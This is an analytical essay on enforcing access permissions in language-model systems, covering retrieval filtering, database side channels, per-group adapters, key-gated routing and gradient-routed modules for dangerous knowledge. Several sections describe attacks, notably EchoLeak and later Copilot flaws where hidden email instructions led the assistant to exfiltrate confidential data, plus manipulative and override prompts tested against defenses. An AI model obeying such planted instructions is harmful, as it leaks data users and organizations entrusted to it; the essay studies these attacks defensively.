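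Arceo and Narsing assume that the model may reveal anything in its input. They tested their system on 300 invented documents, split evenly among finance, engineering and legal departments, with 300 questions from users in one department about another's documents. The system's permission check reduced the share of these questions that retrieved at least one forbidden passage from 98 to 100 percent down to zero. They also tried 90 manipulative prompts, such as claims to be someone else, and the check reduced the share that retrieved forbidden passages from between 62 and 80 percent to zero. The check added about 19 milliseconds to replies that took several seconds.

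These zeros are supported by more than sampling, because the code excludes forbidden passages whatever the question, as long as the labels, the login and the database's filter are correct. A check on the user's own computer also stopped every leak in the test, but someone who tampers with that computer can skip it. Arceo and Narsing therefore run the check on the server, although this made replies about three seconds slower.

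Government users already have similar systems, including on the Pentagon's classified networks. Retrieval also weakens Harding's catch-22. The Iraq specialist's assistant can use every Iraq report the specialist is allowed to read, while the China report stays in the library. But an agency that buys such a system as a managed service has to trust the contractor, because Arceo and Narsing's guarantee doesn't cover a compromised server or an insider who runs it.

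### Filtering before or after the search

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an insurance officer who may see claim 4471 but not claim 4472. If the system filters before the search, the search never includes claim 4472. If it filters afterward, the search ranks both claims, and other code has to remove 4472 before the model reads the results. Filtering afterward is the easiest design to build, but the paper calls it insufficient on its own because a single faulty filter would let the claim through. The safest option is a separate index for each group, though companies with many overlapping groups would have to store many copies of the same documents.

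Filtering after the search can also lose documents that the user may read. Suppose the officer may read 1 percent of the library and the search fetches the 25 closest passages. If the passages she may read are no more relevant than the rest, the chance that she may read none of the 25 is 0.99²⁵, or 78 percent. In Arceo and Narsing's test, filtering after the search found all the relevant permitted passages in a library of 100 passages but only 0.2 percent of them in a library of 50,000. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), a study of assistants that remember earlier conversations, found no loss from late filtering, but each of its searches had only eight distracting items and kept the top 20 results, so the permitted items always fit.

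Programmers can also forget a filter. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) points out that if every tool has to add its own filter for every table it reads, a system with 20 tools and 50 tables has up to 1,000 places where a filter could be left out. A missing filter would leak data without producing an error message. Moving the rule into the database solves this, because a query that tries to bypass the rule fails. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated typical filter bugs and found leaks in two of 1,000 queries when the application did the filtering, and none when the database did.

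Those tests count only the records that the database returns, but a database can reveal hidden records in other ways. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, attacked widely used databases that sometimes run a query on all the data and remove forbidden results afterward. In PostgreSQL, the response time revealed whether hidden records matched a query. On a test database of a million patients, a doctor allowed to see only one clinic's patients could detect such matches with more than 99.9 percent accuracy by repeating each measurement up to four times. About 30 correct yes-or-no results were enough to work out a hidden nine-digit Social Security number. In the text-search programs Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, relevance scores revealed approximate pieces of hidden documents.

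This violates noninterference even though the database never returns a forbidden record. PostgreSQL can be made to apply the permission rule first, but this often slows it down considerably. The attacker must also be free to choose queries and measure the results. A clerk who can only type questions to an assistant has much less of that freedom, unless the assistant writes database queries on request.

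### Telling the model to ignore a document

A developer might skip the filter and give the model every relevant passage, with an instruction not to use the ones the user isn't allowed to see. The boundary then depends again on the model following instructions, as it did with the written rules that failed to prevent leaks in Permit's tests. *ARBITER* (2025) tested several models with unfiltered retrieval and found that they made the right access decision only 42 to 46 percent of the time.

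Even an obedient model differs from one that never received the passage, because anything in the input can affect any word of the reply. If the biopsy result is in the input and the clerk asks how long to schedule for the patient's next visit, the model might suggest an hour instead of 15 minutes without mentioning cancer. The clerk would still learn something about the result, and a reviewer comparing the reply with the pathology report would find no shared words.

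Filters on the reply have the same weakness. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from SudoLM's) surveyed 118 studies of defenses for retrieval systems. In the paper's own tests, one filter removed any run of eight words that matched a protected document. It reduced the copying of longer passages to zero, but an attacker who could ask three questions and adapt to the replies still recovered 48 percent of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B.

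AI can also do the filtering before the main model answers. ARBITER's filter was right 85 percent of the time, but according to Liu and colleagues' survey it scored slightly worse than a simple fixed filter, with an F1 of 0.89 against 0.93 to 0.94. An AI filter may still be useful for unlabeled documents, but there is little reason to have a model guess labels that already exist.

The survey also gives reason for caution about the whole field. Of the 118 studies, 108 report that their defense improved protection, but only 11 let an attacker ask several questions and learn from the replies. The researchers who proposed a defense nearly always ran the tests themselves.

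### Which documents may train a shared model

Bhatt and colleagues want to keep training on private documents. They think fine-tuning teaches a model an organization's specialized knowledge better than retrieval does, and shortens the input the model needs for each question. Under their rule, a user may use a fine-tuned model only if that user may read every document in its fine-tuning data. This is close to what Bell–LaPadula requires of a text that combines several documents.

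Imagine a graph with users on one side and documents on the other, and a line from each user to each document that the user may read. For three hospital employees and four documents, the lines might be:

| Document | Physician | Nurse | Billing clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | Line | Line | Line |
| Treatment guide | Line | Line | None |
| Pathology reports | Line | Line | None |
| Billing rules | None | None | Line |

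The handbook is the only document all three employees may read, so it is the only one that may train a model they all use. The physician and the nurse can share a better model, trained on the handbook, the treatment guide and the pathology reports. A model for the clerk alone could learn from the handbook and the billing rules.

Each of these choices is a biclique, a set of users and a set of documents with a line between every user and every document. The more users the hospital includes, the fewer documents it can usually train on. If the administrator has already chosen the users, the software selects every document that all of them may read. Otherwise, Bhatt and colleagues suggest looking for the biclique with the most lines. The model for all three employees has 3 × 1 = 3 lines, the one for the physician and nurse has 2 × 3 = 6, and the clerk's has 1 × 2 = 2. The software would choose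 the physician and nurse's model, and the clerk would use a general one.

Finding the largest biclique is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large graph. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning uses a shortcut. For each existing access list, it finds the documents that everyone on the list may read, then adds any other users who may read all of them. It keeps the largest result. This should work well in companies where a few lists govern most files. However, counting user-document pairs treats every document as equally useful, and a hospital might care more about its billing rules than its handbook. Bhatt and colleagues suggest giving important users and documents extra weight.

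Changes in access are harder to handle with a fine-tuned model than with retrieval. If the hospital takes the nurse off the list for pathology reports, the nurse's next search will leave those reports out. The fine-tuned model has already learned from the reports, so the hospital has to take the model away from the nurse or retrain it without them. Bhatt and colleagues leave access lists that change or contain errors to future work.

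Under the same rule, when a fine-tuned model is used with retrieval, everyone in the conversation must have permission to read all the model's fine-tuning documents and every passage it retrieves. If Bob works for another company, there may be no fine-tuned model that meets this condition, in which case the assistant has to use a public one.

### Wrong and outdated permissions

A permission check enforces whatever the access lists contain, including mistakes. Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's email and files, shows only company data that the employee already has permission to view. But many employees can view far more than anyone intended. Microsoft calls this oversharing and ranks it among the most common risks when organizations introduce Copilot. It says one common cause is sharing a file with a group that contains everyone in the company.

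John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, describes a comedy sketch from December 2026 in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her goals and learns from a restructuring file that she is about to lose her job. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells monitoring for AI agents, told John that he had seen many real cases of agents revealing information to employees who shouldn't have had it. Neither says how often this happens. Such leaks are plausible, though, because an assistant can find a badly shared file in seconds. Employees could always have found the same file by looking through folders for hours, but few bothered.

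A deterministic check guarantees only that access follows the list, which may itself be wrong. If the restructuring file's access list includes all staff, a perfect check will give the file to all staff. The organization has to fix the list, and the assistant makes that more urgent. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes Google's proposal to keep fixed rules as a minimum and add an AI system that can demand further proof or block access. In the paper's example, a sales agent requests a confidential strategy document for an employee who covers financial firms in the Northeast. The employee's credentials are valid, but the document has nothing to do with the employee's work. The AI system will sometimes wrongly refuse access, but as long as it can only add restrictions, it can't grant access that the fixed rules deny. The paper describes a plan and gives no measurements.

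Outdated copies of the rules also lead to violations. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested teams of AI agents after deliberate changes in policy. Agents working from a saved copy of the old policy broke the new one in 50 percent of evaluations. Real offices would see a lower rate, because the test was built around policy changes. In a separate experiment, agents that reread the policy took a permitted action in all 120 cases. Systems can easily avoid the problem by looking up the permissions every time.

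The checking code can also have bugs. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarized emails labeled confidential despite company policies meant to prevent it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that customers noticed the problem on January 21, about two weeks before Microsoft's advisory of February 3. The bug affected only users' own sent and draft folders, so it didn't show anyone another person's mail, but it made a deterministic rule fail the same way every time. Microsoft began releasing a fix in early February, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*.

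### Instructions hidden in documents

An attacker who can't open a file may be able to get its contents through an assistant that can. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, let an outsider do this by sending an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and include confidential data in its reply, in a form that sent the data to the attacker's server without the employee clicking anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it the first known case of hidden instructions extracting data from an AI product in commercial use. Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May, before its public disclosure in June. Microsoft found no evidence that it had been used in a real attack.

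The employee can pass every document check while this happens, because they have permission to read both the email and the confidential files. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) concludes for this reason that verifying identity before retrieval isn't enough. It recommends checking permissions again before the retrieved text reaches the model, but the employee would pass that check too.

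The participant rule protects Alice when she replies to Bob, because Bob is a recipient. It might not have stopped EchoLeak, where the employee was asking a question for her own use and the attacker wasn't an intended recipient. To cover that case, a system would have to count the author of every retrieved document as a participant, or block every route through which a reply could send data outside. The first option would prevent an assistant from using a customer's email and an internal price list in the same answer, which is a large part of what people want it for.

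Later flaws suggest that patching individual routes isn't a lasting solution. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) described in June a flaw that could have let attackers steal data after one click. On December 3, 2026, Cato AI Labs disclosed three more flaws, called ReLeak, that required no click and could start from an unread email. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft has patched all three and that Cato knows of no affected customers. The same team had exposed a similar flaw a year earlier and complained that "too little progress has been made."

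Microsoft is testing a blunter measure that keeps emails from outside or untrusted senders out of Copilot's sources. It is off by default (Asböck, 2026, *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*). Microsoft (2026) notified administrators that general release would start in late January 2027 instead of July 2026. The measure would block attacks that arrive by email from outside, but not those that come from a colleague's account or a shared document.

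### Caches, memories and embeddings

Retrieval systems make copies of what they read, and the copies need permissions too. Suppose a physician asks for a summary of Tuesday's biopsies and the system saves the answer in a cache, a store of past results that it reuses to save time. If a clerk asks something similar an hour later, the system might return the physician's summary without searching the documents again. To prevent this, the system has to give the summary the combined restrictions of every document used to write it and check them again for each reader.

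Assistants that remember past conversations have the same problem. When the assistants in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* shared one memory without permission checks, 82 percent of the inputs they assembled for the model contained at least one forbidden item. When they checked permissions before ranking the stored items, none of 200,000 inputs contained one. The checks also helped the assistants find more of what users were allowed to see, because forbidden items no longer took up space in the results.

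*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants that run continuously, notes that a document removed from the search index can still affect answers through saved inputs and summaries. A hospital that withdraws a report therefore needs a record of everything the software derived from it.

Researchers can train a program to turn an embedding's numbers back into approximate text. Liu and colleagues' survey describes one test in which the recovered text scored 83 out of 100 for similarity to the original, and only 12 after the researchers encrypted the embeddings. In another, embeddings that users had deleted stayed in the index, and an attacker could still recover some of their text until the operator rebuilt the index. Results vary a lot with the subject. A standard recovery program got almost nothing from clinical notes, but it hadn't learned medical language, so the result doesn't show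 that a hospital's embeddings are safe. These attacks need access to the stored numbers. An ordinary user doesn't have that access, but a thief or a contractor's employee might, so embeddings should have the same protection as the documents they came from.

### What the model already knows

Filtering documents can't restrict what the model learned in pretraining, its initial training on huge collections of text. Arceo and Narsing acknowledge that their system secures the model's input, not its parametric memory. If a confidential report leaked onto the internet and into the training data, a clerk could get its contents from the model without any search. Document checks also can't stop a user from piecing a secret together from permitted documents.

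Supporters have a good case for keeping confidential records outside the model. A patient's diagnosis or an informant's name usually exists only in files that the organization controls, so a public model hasn't been trained on it. The organization can label those files, keep them out of training and test the code that restricts access to them. Mislabeled files and hidden instructions remain serious problems, but administrators can correct a label or cut off an outside source without retraining the model.

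Keeping restricted knowledge outside the model doesn't work for dangerous expertise, which a general model learns from public sources and can share without retrieving anything. A laboratory can still use retrieval to protect its unpublished results. But a developer who wants to keep strangers from getting expert help with a pathogen has to change what the model knows or control who can use it.

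## The case for giving each group its own weights

A hospital could give its billing clerks a model trained without any pathology reports and its clinicians a model trained with them. The clerks' model satisfies noninterference exactly, because the reports had no influence on it. No prompt or further training can bring out a diagnosis that the model never learned. Supporters of separate weights treat this arrangement as the standard and look for cheaper ways to approximate it.

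The same arrangement would work for dangerous expertise, with one model that knows virology and another that doesn't. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) calls this the gold standard. A developer would train a separate model for each capability profile, the set of abilities available to one group of users. But pretraining a leading model costs far too much to repeat for every group.

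Splitting the data also makes each model worse. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2024) used ten categories of recipes to stand in for the files of ten departments. It compared models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 16 means the model is as uncertain about each next token as if it were choosing evenly among 16. One model fine-tuned on all the recipes scored 15.6, while models fine-tuned on one category each scored 27.9 on their own category. For reviews of 50 movies, the corresponding scores were 41.6 and 54.2. Similarly, a model trained only on the billing office's emails may not learn how the hospital writes emails.

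Retrieval would avoid both problems, but Segal and colleagues think it may not be enough to teach a model an organization's style and vocabulary. Bhatt and colleagues' rule would still limit a fine-tuned model to people who are allowed to read every private document it was trained on. With separate weights, everyone can use the same general model, and only the weights trained on private documents have to differ between groups.

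### Adapters

The usual way to add a private part is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. The developer freezes such a matrix W, which has d rows and k columns, and trains two thin matrices beside it:

W′ = W + BA.

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. For an input x, the layer computes Wx + BAx. Switching the adapter off removes the second term and leaves the original model.

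One matrix in an 800-million-parameter model that Roland and colleagues trained has 6,400 rows and 1,600 columns, or 10,240,000 weights. At rank 128, B has 819,200 weights and A has 204,800, so the adapter for this matrix is a tenth of the matrix's size. The model has two matrices of this size in each of its 24 layers, so a full adapter has 49.2 million weights, about 6 percent of the model. At rank 8, a common choice for small private datasets, it would have about 3 million.

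Adapters can satisfy noninterference too. In the earlier example of a firm with a single weight for typical pay, training on both documents moved the shared weight from 40,000 to 120,000. Suppose the firm instead trains w on the open document, freezes it at 40,000, and then trains an adapter b on the restricted document by minimizing (40,000 + b − 200,000)², which gives b = 160,000. The finance office gets 200,000 with the adapter on, while the clerk, without the adapter, gets the same 40,000 as if the restricted document didn't exist.

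Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AdapterSwap* on four models with about 7 billion parameters each. They treated 21 websites as access groups and trained one adapter on each. They then showed the model the first half of a document and measured perplexity on the second half. For each query, software picked the adapter that seemed to match best.

| Model | Right adapter allowed | Right adapter withheld | Two best matches averaged, all adapters allowed |
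|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 |
| Llama 2 | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 |

Withholding a site's adapter inevitably made the models much worse at completing that site's documents, because no other adapter had been trained on them. The very low scores in the first column mainly reflect memorization, since each adapter was trained on its documents ten times and tested on the same ones. The scores don't measure how well an adapter would answer new questions about a hospital's records.

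Adapters also make it easier to delete data and change access. If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital retrains only the adapter trained on the patient's file. If the hospital decides to let clerks see diagnoses, an administrator can add the pathology adapter to the clerks' list without retraining anything, provided the adapters work together.

Adapters suit broad groups better than fine-grained permissions. The smallest group in Fleshman and colleagues' test had more than 10,000 documents. A nurse who may read only her own patients' records would need something close to one adapter per patient, each trained on a few pages. A retrieval system can enforce the same rule with a label on each page.

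### Measuring the separation

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal test of whether a system enforces the boundaries between its groups. It defines a security domain as a set of records that require the same credentials. Each domain has its own weights, and an answer passes if the model produced it using only general weights and the weights of domains the user may access. An auditor can check this from the code, without judging the content of the answer.

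Code can have bugs, so they also measure what they call access advantage. The measure compares how well the model does with the weights for a domain and with weights for unrelated domains. If s(q, S) is the score on question q with the weights for the set of domains S, a system has an access advantage of at least α when

average of [ s(q, Sᵤ) − s(q, Sᵥ) ] ≥ α.

Sᵤ contains the domains that the question is about, and Sᵥ contains none of them. For example, if the model answers 70 percent of finance questions correctly with the finance adapter and 45 percent with the personnel adapter, the advantage is 0.25.

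Jayaraman and colleagues use two versions of the score. The utility gap index compares how useful the answers are, as in the finance example. The domain distinguishability index uses membership inference, an attack meant to determine from a model's outputs whether a particular text was in its training data. They report that their adapters enforced the boundaries on five public datasets, including WMDP.

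A large advantage is good evidence that the switch works, but it doesn't show that little information leaks. In the finance example, users without access still got 45 percent right. Those correct answers might come from leaked records, general knowledge or guessing, and we can't distinguish these from the difference between two scores alone. They are especially hard to distinguish on WMDP, because a general model may have learned much of the material in pretraining.

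### Users in several groups

A nurse may need both the ward notes and the drug guide. Jayaraman and colleagues describe three ways to serve such a user. Activate gives each domain one adapter and switches on the ones the user is allowed to use. Merge combines several trained adapters into one. Union trains a new adapter for each combination of domains that users need, using the pooled documents from those domains.

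Union gives the most predictable result, but ten domains could require up to 1,023 adapters, one for each combination. Merging needs only ten, but it can fail badly, as the last column of the table above shows. For three of the four models, averaging the two best matches gave worse predictions than withholding the right adapter. Each adapter was trained with the others off, so combining them can change the model's activations in ways that none of them was trained to handle. Fleshman and colleagues also tried averaging all the permitted adapters but left out the results because they were poor.

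*AC-LoRA* (2025) describes a system that stores each adapter with the embeddings of the documents it was trained on. The system retrieves only adapters that the user may access and whose documents resemble the question. It then mixes their outputs using the similarity scores, without further training. Its answers were at least as good as those from other methods of combining adapters.

### Learning from every group

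With ordinary adapters, clerks gain nothing from the pathology files, not even harmless details such as how the hospital formats a letter. Segal and colleagues propose DOMBA, a method that lets everyone benefit from all the files while suppressing the secrets in them.

The organization splits its access groups into two halves and trains one submodel on each. Both learn the house style, but a secret that appears in only one half is known to only one submodel. When the system writes, it considers each possible next token t and takes the lower of the two submodels' scores:

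P(t) ∝ min( p₁(t)/g₁, p₂(t)/g₂ ).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two submodels give the token, and g₁ and g₂ are the geometric means of each submodel's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Dividing by g₁ and g₂ puts the submodels on a common scale. Suppose the token is the code name of a merger, and its score is 900 in the submodel trained on the board's papers and 2 in the other. Averaging the scores would give 451 and make the name very likely to appear, but the minimum is 2.

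Board members should be able to get the code name, so for them the organization also fine-tunes the other submodel on the board's papers. Both submodels then give the name a high score, so the minimum of the two scores is also high.

On the recipes, DOMBA's perplexity for permitted text was 16.9, close to the 15.6 of the unprotected model, which was trained on everything. Segal and colleagues also tested how often an attacker could tell a real secret, such as an unusual ingredient, from a decoy. Against DOMBA, the attack succeeded 54 percent of the time on recipes and 62 percent on movie reviews, compared with 81 and 83 percent against the unprotected model and 50 percent for guessing. DOMBA therefore leaks far less than the unprotected model but does not achieve noninterference.

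The method runs two models for every answer, which roughly doubles the computation. The experiments used a 2018 model with 117 million parameters, chosen partly because it knew little about recent movies. A bigger difficulty is that the two halves must not share secrets. The board, the lawyers, the finance office and the personnel department may all have papers about the same merger, in which case they have to be in the same half. If enough groups are linked this way, no split is possible. Segal and colleagues expect that most organizations could find one, but they haven't tested this.

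### Choosing the adapter

Separate weights protect a secret only if the software activates the right ones. In Jayaraman and colleagues' design, a system outside the model checks the user's login and looks up which domains they may access. Users can't see or change that list, even through their prompts. IBM describes a similar open-source project that has one adapter for each domain and uses fixed policies to control which requests may use each adapter.

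AdapterSwap also applies permissions with ordinary code, but restricted documents can still slightly change what an uncleared user sees. The software that matches questions to adapters was fitted on sample documents from every group, so restricted documents can affect which of the permitted adapters it picks. An organization could prevent this by fitting the matching software separately for each set of permissions.

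In October 2026, *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy) described LOCKET, a system that uses a secret key to choose between two adapters. The revealing adapter is trained on raw text, and the defended adapter is trained on the same text with names and other personal details blanked out. The key is a single special token at the start of the input. A small network reads the model's activations at that position and selects an adapter. Without a valid key, it selects the defended one.

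LOCKET defends well against forged role signals, which were a weakness of models trained to answer by role. Its base model reads from left to right, so the activations at one position can't depend on later tokens. Therefore, nothing that a user or a retrieved document adds after the first token can change the choice of adapter. Shaaban and Elmahallawy tested 3,922 prompts, including some that tried to override the rules and some with real keys in the wrong place, and the network chose the correct adapter every time. They also put each of the 128,259 tokens in the vocabulary in the first position, and only the key selected the revealing adapter.

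But the network reads only one fixed token, so a line of server code could replace it by looking up the key in a list and selecting the adapter, with no training. LOCKET does make a stolen key easier to replace than SudoLM does, because the organization only has to refit the small network and can keep both adapters.

In the experiments, attackers also did better than chance even when the system chose the correct adapter. One test asked them to pick the real name in a human-rights court case from 50 candidates, which gave blind guessing a 2 percent success rate. With the key, the attack on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model succeeded 52.6 percent of the time. Without the key, it succeeded 7.5 percent of the time on that model and between 5 and 12 percent across all five models. Some of the success without the key may come from clues in the text or from court cases that the base model already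 knew. But the defended adapter did learn from the restricted documents, and blanking out names doesn't remove every clue to them.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy also tried membership inference, which scored 0.63 against the defended adapter trained on blanked-out text and 0.50, the level of chance, against one trained with differential privacy. An adapter never trained on the documents would have nothing from them to leak, but it also couldn't give clerks the harmless parts.

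### Modules trained from the start

A hospital can keep its records out of the base model and put them in an adapter. This is harder for an AI developer to do with virology, which the base model learns in pretraining. The developer could filter virology out of the pretraining data and add it back in an adapter. Roland and colleagues tested that approach and, in July 2026, proposed an alternative called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which trains the general model and all its removable parts in a single run.

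Each layer of a standard language model contains a block called an MLP, which processes each token's activations separately. GRAM keeps this block as the core and puts several smaller ones beside it, one for each restricted domain. The layer's output is

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in).

Here h_in is the input to the layer, E₁ is the core block, and E₂ to E_N are the small modules. Each m is a switch set to 1 or 0, and m₁ is always 1. In the main experiment, the four modules were for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

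A gradient tells training how to adjust each weight to improve the model's predictions. Gradient routing uses the label on each batch of text to decide which weights receive an adjustment:

| Batch | Parts switched on | Weights that training updates |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Core; in 20 percent of batches, also one module chosen at random | Everything switched on |
| Virology | Core and virology module | Virology module every time; shared weights in 50 percent of batches |

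The percentages are settings from the main experiment, and the other restricted domains work like virology. The shared weights are everything outside the modules, including the core blocks. Training on general batches sometimes includes a module, so that the model learns to work with it on. When Roland and colleagues left this step out of a smaller experiment, switching on a module made the model noticeably worse at general text.

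After training, the server sets the switches for each user. An ordinary user gets (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and a vetted virologist gets (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). A module that is off contributes nothing to the answer. The server can also set a switch between 0 and 1, which restores the ability gradually and leaves performance on general text unchanged.

Virology batches update GRAM's shared weights half the time, so GRAM doesn't satisfy noninterference even when the virology module is off. An adapter on a frozen, perfectly filtered model does satisfy it. GRAM is therefore a poor choice for protecting an informant's name, which the shared weights could store. For dangerous expertise, it is more useful to ask how much remains when the module is off than whether noninterference holds.

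### Measuring knowledge in training compute

Roland and colleagues answer that question with a measure called the compute ratio. Loss is a number that falls as a model's predictions improve, but it falls more and more slowly with training, so a small difference in loss can represent a lot of training. The compute ratio converts loss into the amount of training that a baseline model would need to reach it. The baseline is an ordinary model that learns from all the text, including the restricted domains.

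For each domain, they fit a curve L(s) to the baseline's loss after s training steps. If the baseline finishes with loss ℓ₀ and the model being tested has loss ℓ, then

compute ratio = L⁻¹(ℓ) / L⁻¹(ℓ₀),

where L⁻¹(ℓ) is the number of steps the baseline needs to reach loss ℓ. Suppose the curve for virology is L(s) = 20 / s^0.2 and the baseline trains for 100,000 steps, ending with a loss of 2.0. A model with its virology module off has a loss of 2.2. The baseline reached 2.2 after about 62,000 steps, so the ratio is 0.62. A loss only 10 percent higher therefore amounts to 38 percent less training.

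A good system has ratios near 1 for general text and permitted domains, and low ratios for forbidden ones. Even a model that has never seen a virology paper won't score zero, because it has learned English and some biology elsewhere, so the system is best compared with a model trained on filtered data.

A first experiment used 2 million simple children's stories on 48 topics, with four topics restricted. The models had about 26 million parameters. The last column gives the ratio after brief fine-tuning on the restricted topics.

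| Method | General stories | Permitted topics | Forbidden topics | Forbidden topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matched the separate models with a single training run. The adapters did worse on general stories because part of the fixed training budget went to a second phase. Unlearning, which is meant to remove the topics from a finished model, failed after a little fine-tuning.

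The models' stories show the effect more directly. In one prompt, a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. With the module for alien stories on, GRAM continued the story with a small, glowing alien. With the module off, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields.

The story results also depended on how often the shared weights learned from restricted batches. Going from never to always raised the ratio from 0.90 to 0.97 for general stories and from 0.69 to 0.89 for forbidden topics. A developer can therefore get stronger separation by accepting a slightly worse general model.

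### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each restricted domain. Lisp stood in for a company's private code. The general data included ordinary papers in the same format as the restricted ones, so that the measurements wouldn't simply reflect how well a model had learned that format.

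GRAM and the adapters both came close to the filtered models on general text, permitted domains and forbidden domains. On virology, GRAM reached a ratio of about 0.98 with its module on, and the adapter reached about 0.95. Filtering took five training runs and five models to support five profiles, while GRAM and the adapters each used no more training compute than the single baseline model.

Zhang and colleagues argued that dividing a model's weights by permission is impractical because restricted knowledge is nearly impossible to separate from general ability without harming the model. Roland and colleagues found evidence against this for broad, clearly labeled domains, where general performance barely fell, but they agree that a clean separation may be impossible where a forbidden ability overlaps heavily with a permitted one.

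Switching off a module mostly affected the model's predictions of specialized words. In one sentence about a herpes virus, the model became much worse at predicting terms such as "latency" and "viral", while its predictions of ordinary words hardly changed.

To test whether the knowledge was gone, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from each forbidden domain, about half a million tokens. They trained for up to 200 passes over the text and kept the best result. GRAM and the adapters resisted relearning about as well as the filtered models. The unlearned model had looked good before fine-tuning but recovered most of what it had lost. The test represents an attacker with little data, and they expect that an attacker with much more could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

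### Missing labels

All these methods require labels showing which documents are restricted, and nobody labels billions of web pages perfectly. Roland and colleagues therefore removed half the labels when training models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and the adapters had to treat unlabeled documents as general text, so the shared weights learned any virology those documents contained. GRAM switched on and updated the core and every module for unlabeled documents.

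With all four modules off, GRAM's ratio for the forbidden domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. GRAM did slightly worse on general text, with a ratio of 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering. Without complete labels, filtering, the supposed gold standard, removed much less than GRAM did.

The likely explanation is that the labeled papers first train the virology module to handle most of that subject, so it also absorbs most of what the model later learns from unlabeled virology papers. Other studies of gradient routing have found the same effect, but Roland and colleagues haven't confirmed that it explains their result.

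This is a strong argument for GRAM over filtering when a developer's labels are incomplete. It is much weaker for confidential records, because an unlabeled pathology report would still update the shared weights every time it appeared in training. The model could have memorized one patient's diagnosis even with an average of 0.60 across the whole domain.

### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more training data for larger models. They compared GRAM and the adapters with a filtered model trained on general text and virology but not the other three domains. Both methods stayed close to the filtered model at every size.

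The separation also improved as the models grew. General and virology performance stayed high, but the ratio for forbidden domains fell. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn basic language, which carries over between subjects. Larger models learn more specialized facts, and a model can't pick those up from text on other subjects.

Resistance to fine-tuning also seemed to improve with model size, but this is harder to interpret because the attacker always had about half a million tokens to fine-tune on. That was about 22 percent of the training data for a forbidden domain at the smallest size and about 0.2 percent at the largest. Some of the improvement may come from the attack becoming weaker relative to the model's training, rather than from the knowledge becoming harder to restore.

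There is also less evidence for the largest models. Roland and colleagues trained the two largest sizes only once each, and the others three times. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology because they had changed how the software combined adjustments from different batches without changing another setting to match. They regard that result as an anomaly.

### Sixteen profiles from four modules

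Four modules that can each be on or off have 16 possible settings. A developer using filtering would need a separate training run for each setting, and each additional domain would double the number of runs. With GRAM, a single run covers all the settings, and each additional domain adds one module to that run.

This advantage depends on the modules working together. Roland and colleagues compared models with only the virology part on to models with all four parts on. GRAM's virology performance stayed the same, but the adapters got worse in every domain when their outputs were added together. This decline is consistent with the trouble Fleshman and colleagues had when averaging adapters. Nobody yet knows why GRAM's modules combine better, even though GRAM never trains with all four on when every document has a label.

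The published results cover the profile with no modules on, the four profiles with one on, and the profile with all four on. The ten profiles with two or three modules on probably work too, but a developer would need to test them before promising a customer both virology and cybersecurity. Roland and colleagues used up to 20 modules with the children's stories. General performance held steady, but the ratio for forbidden topics rose modestly, so the separation weakened a little.

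### From experiment to product

The largest GRAM model has 5 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The experiments also stop after pretraining, before the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and hold conversations. That training could strengthen or weaken the separation. For instance, if the example conversations touch on virology, some virology knowledge might end up in the shared weights.

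Nearly all the results are reported as prediction loss, which is usually a good guide to how well a model performs on practical tasks. But a developer deciding whom to trust with virology needs to know what someone could accomplish with the model's help. A ratio of 0.6 can't be used to determine this, because the model might lack exactly the knowledge that a dangerous project needs, or only the jargon.

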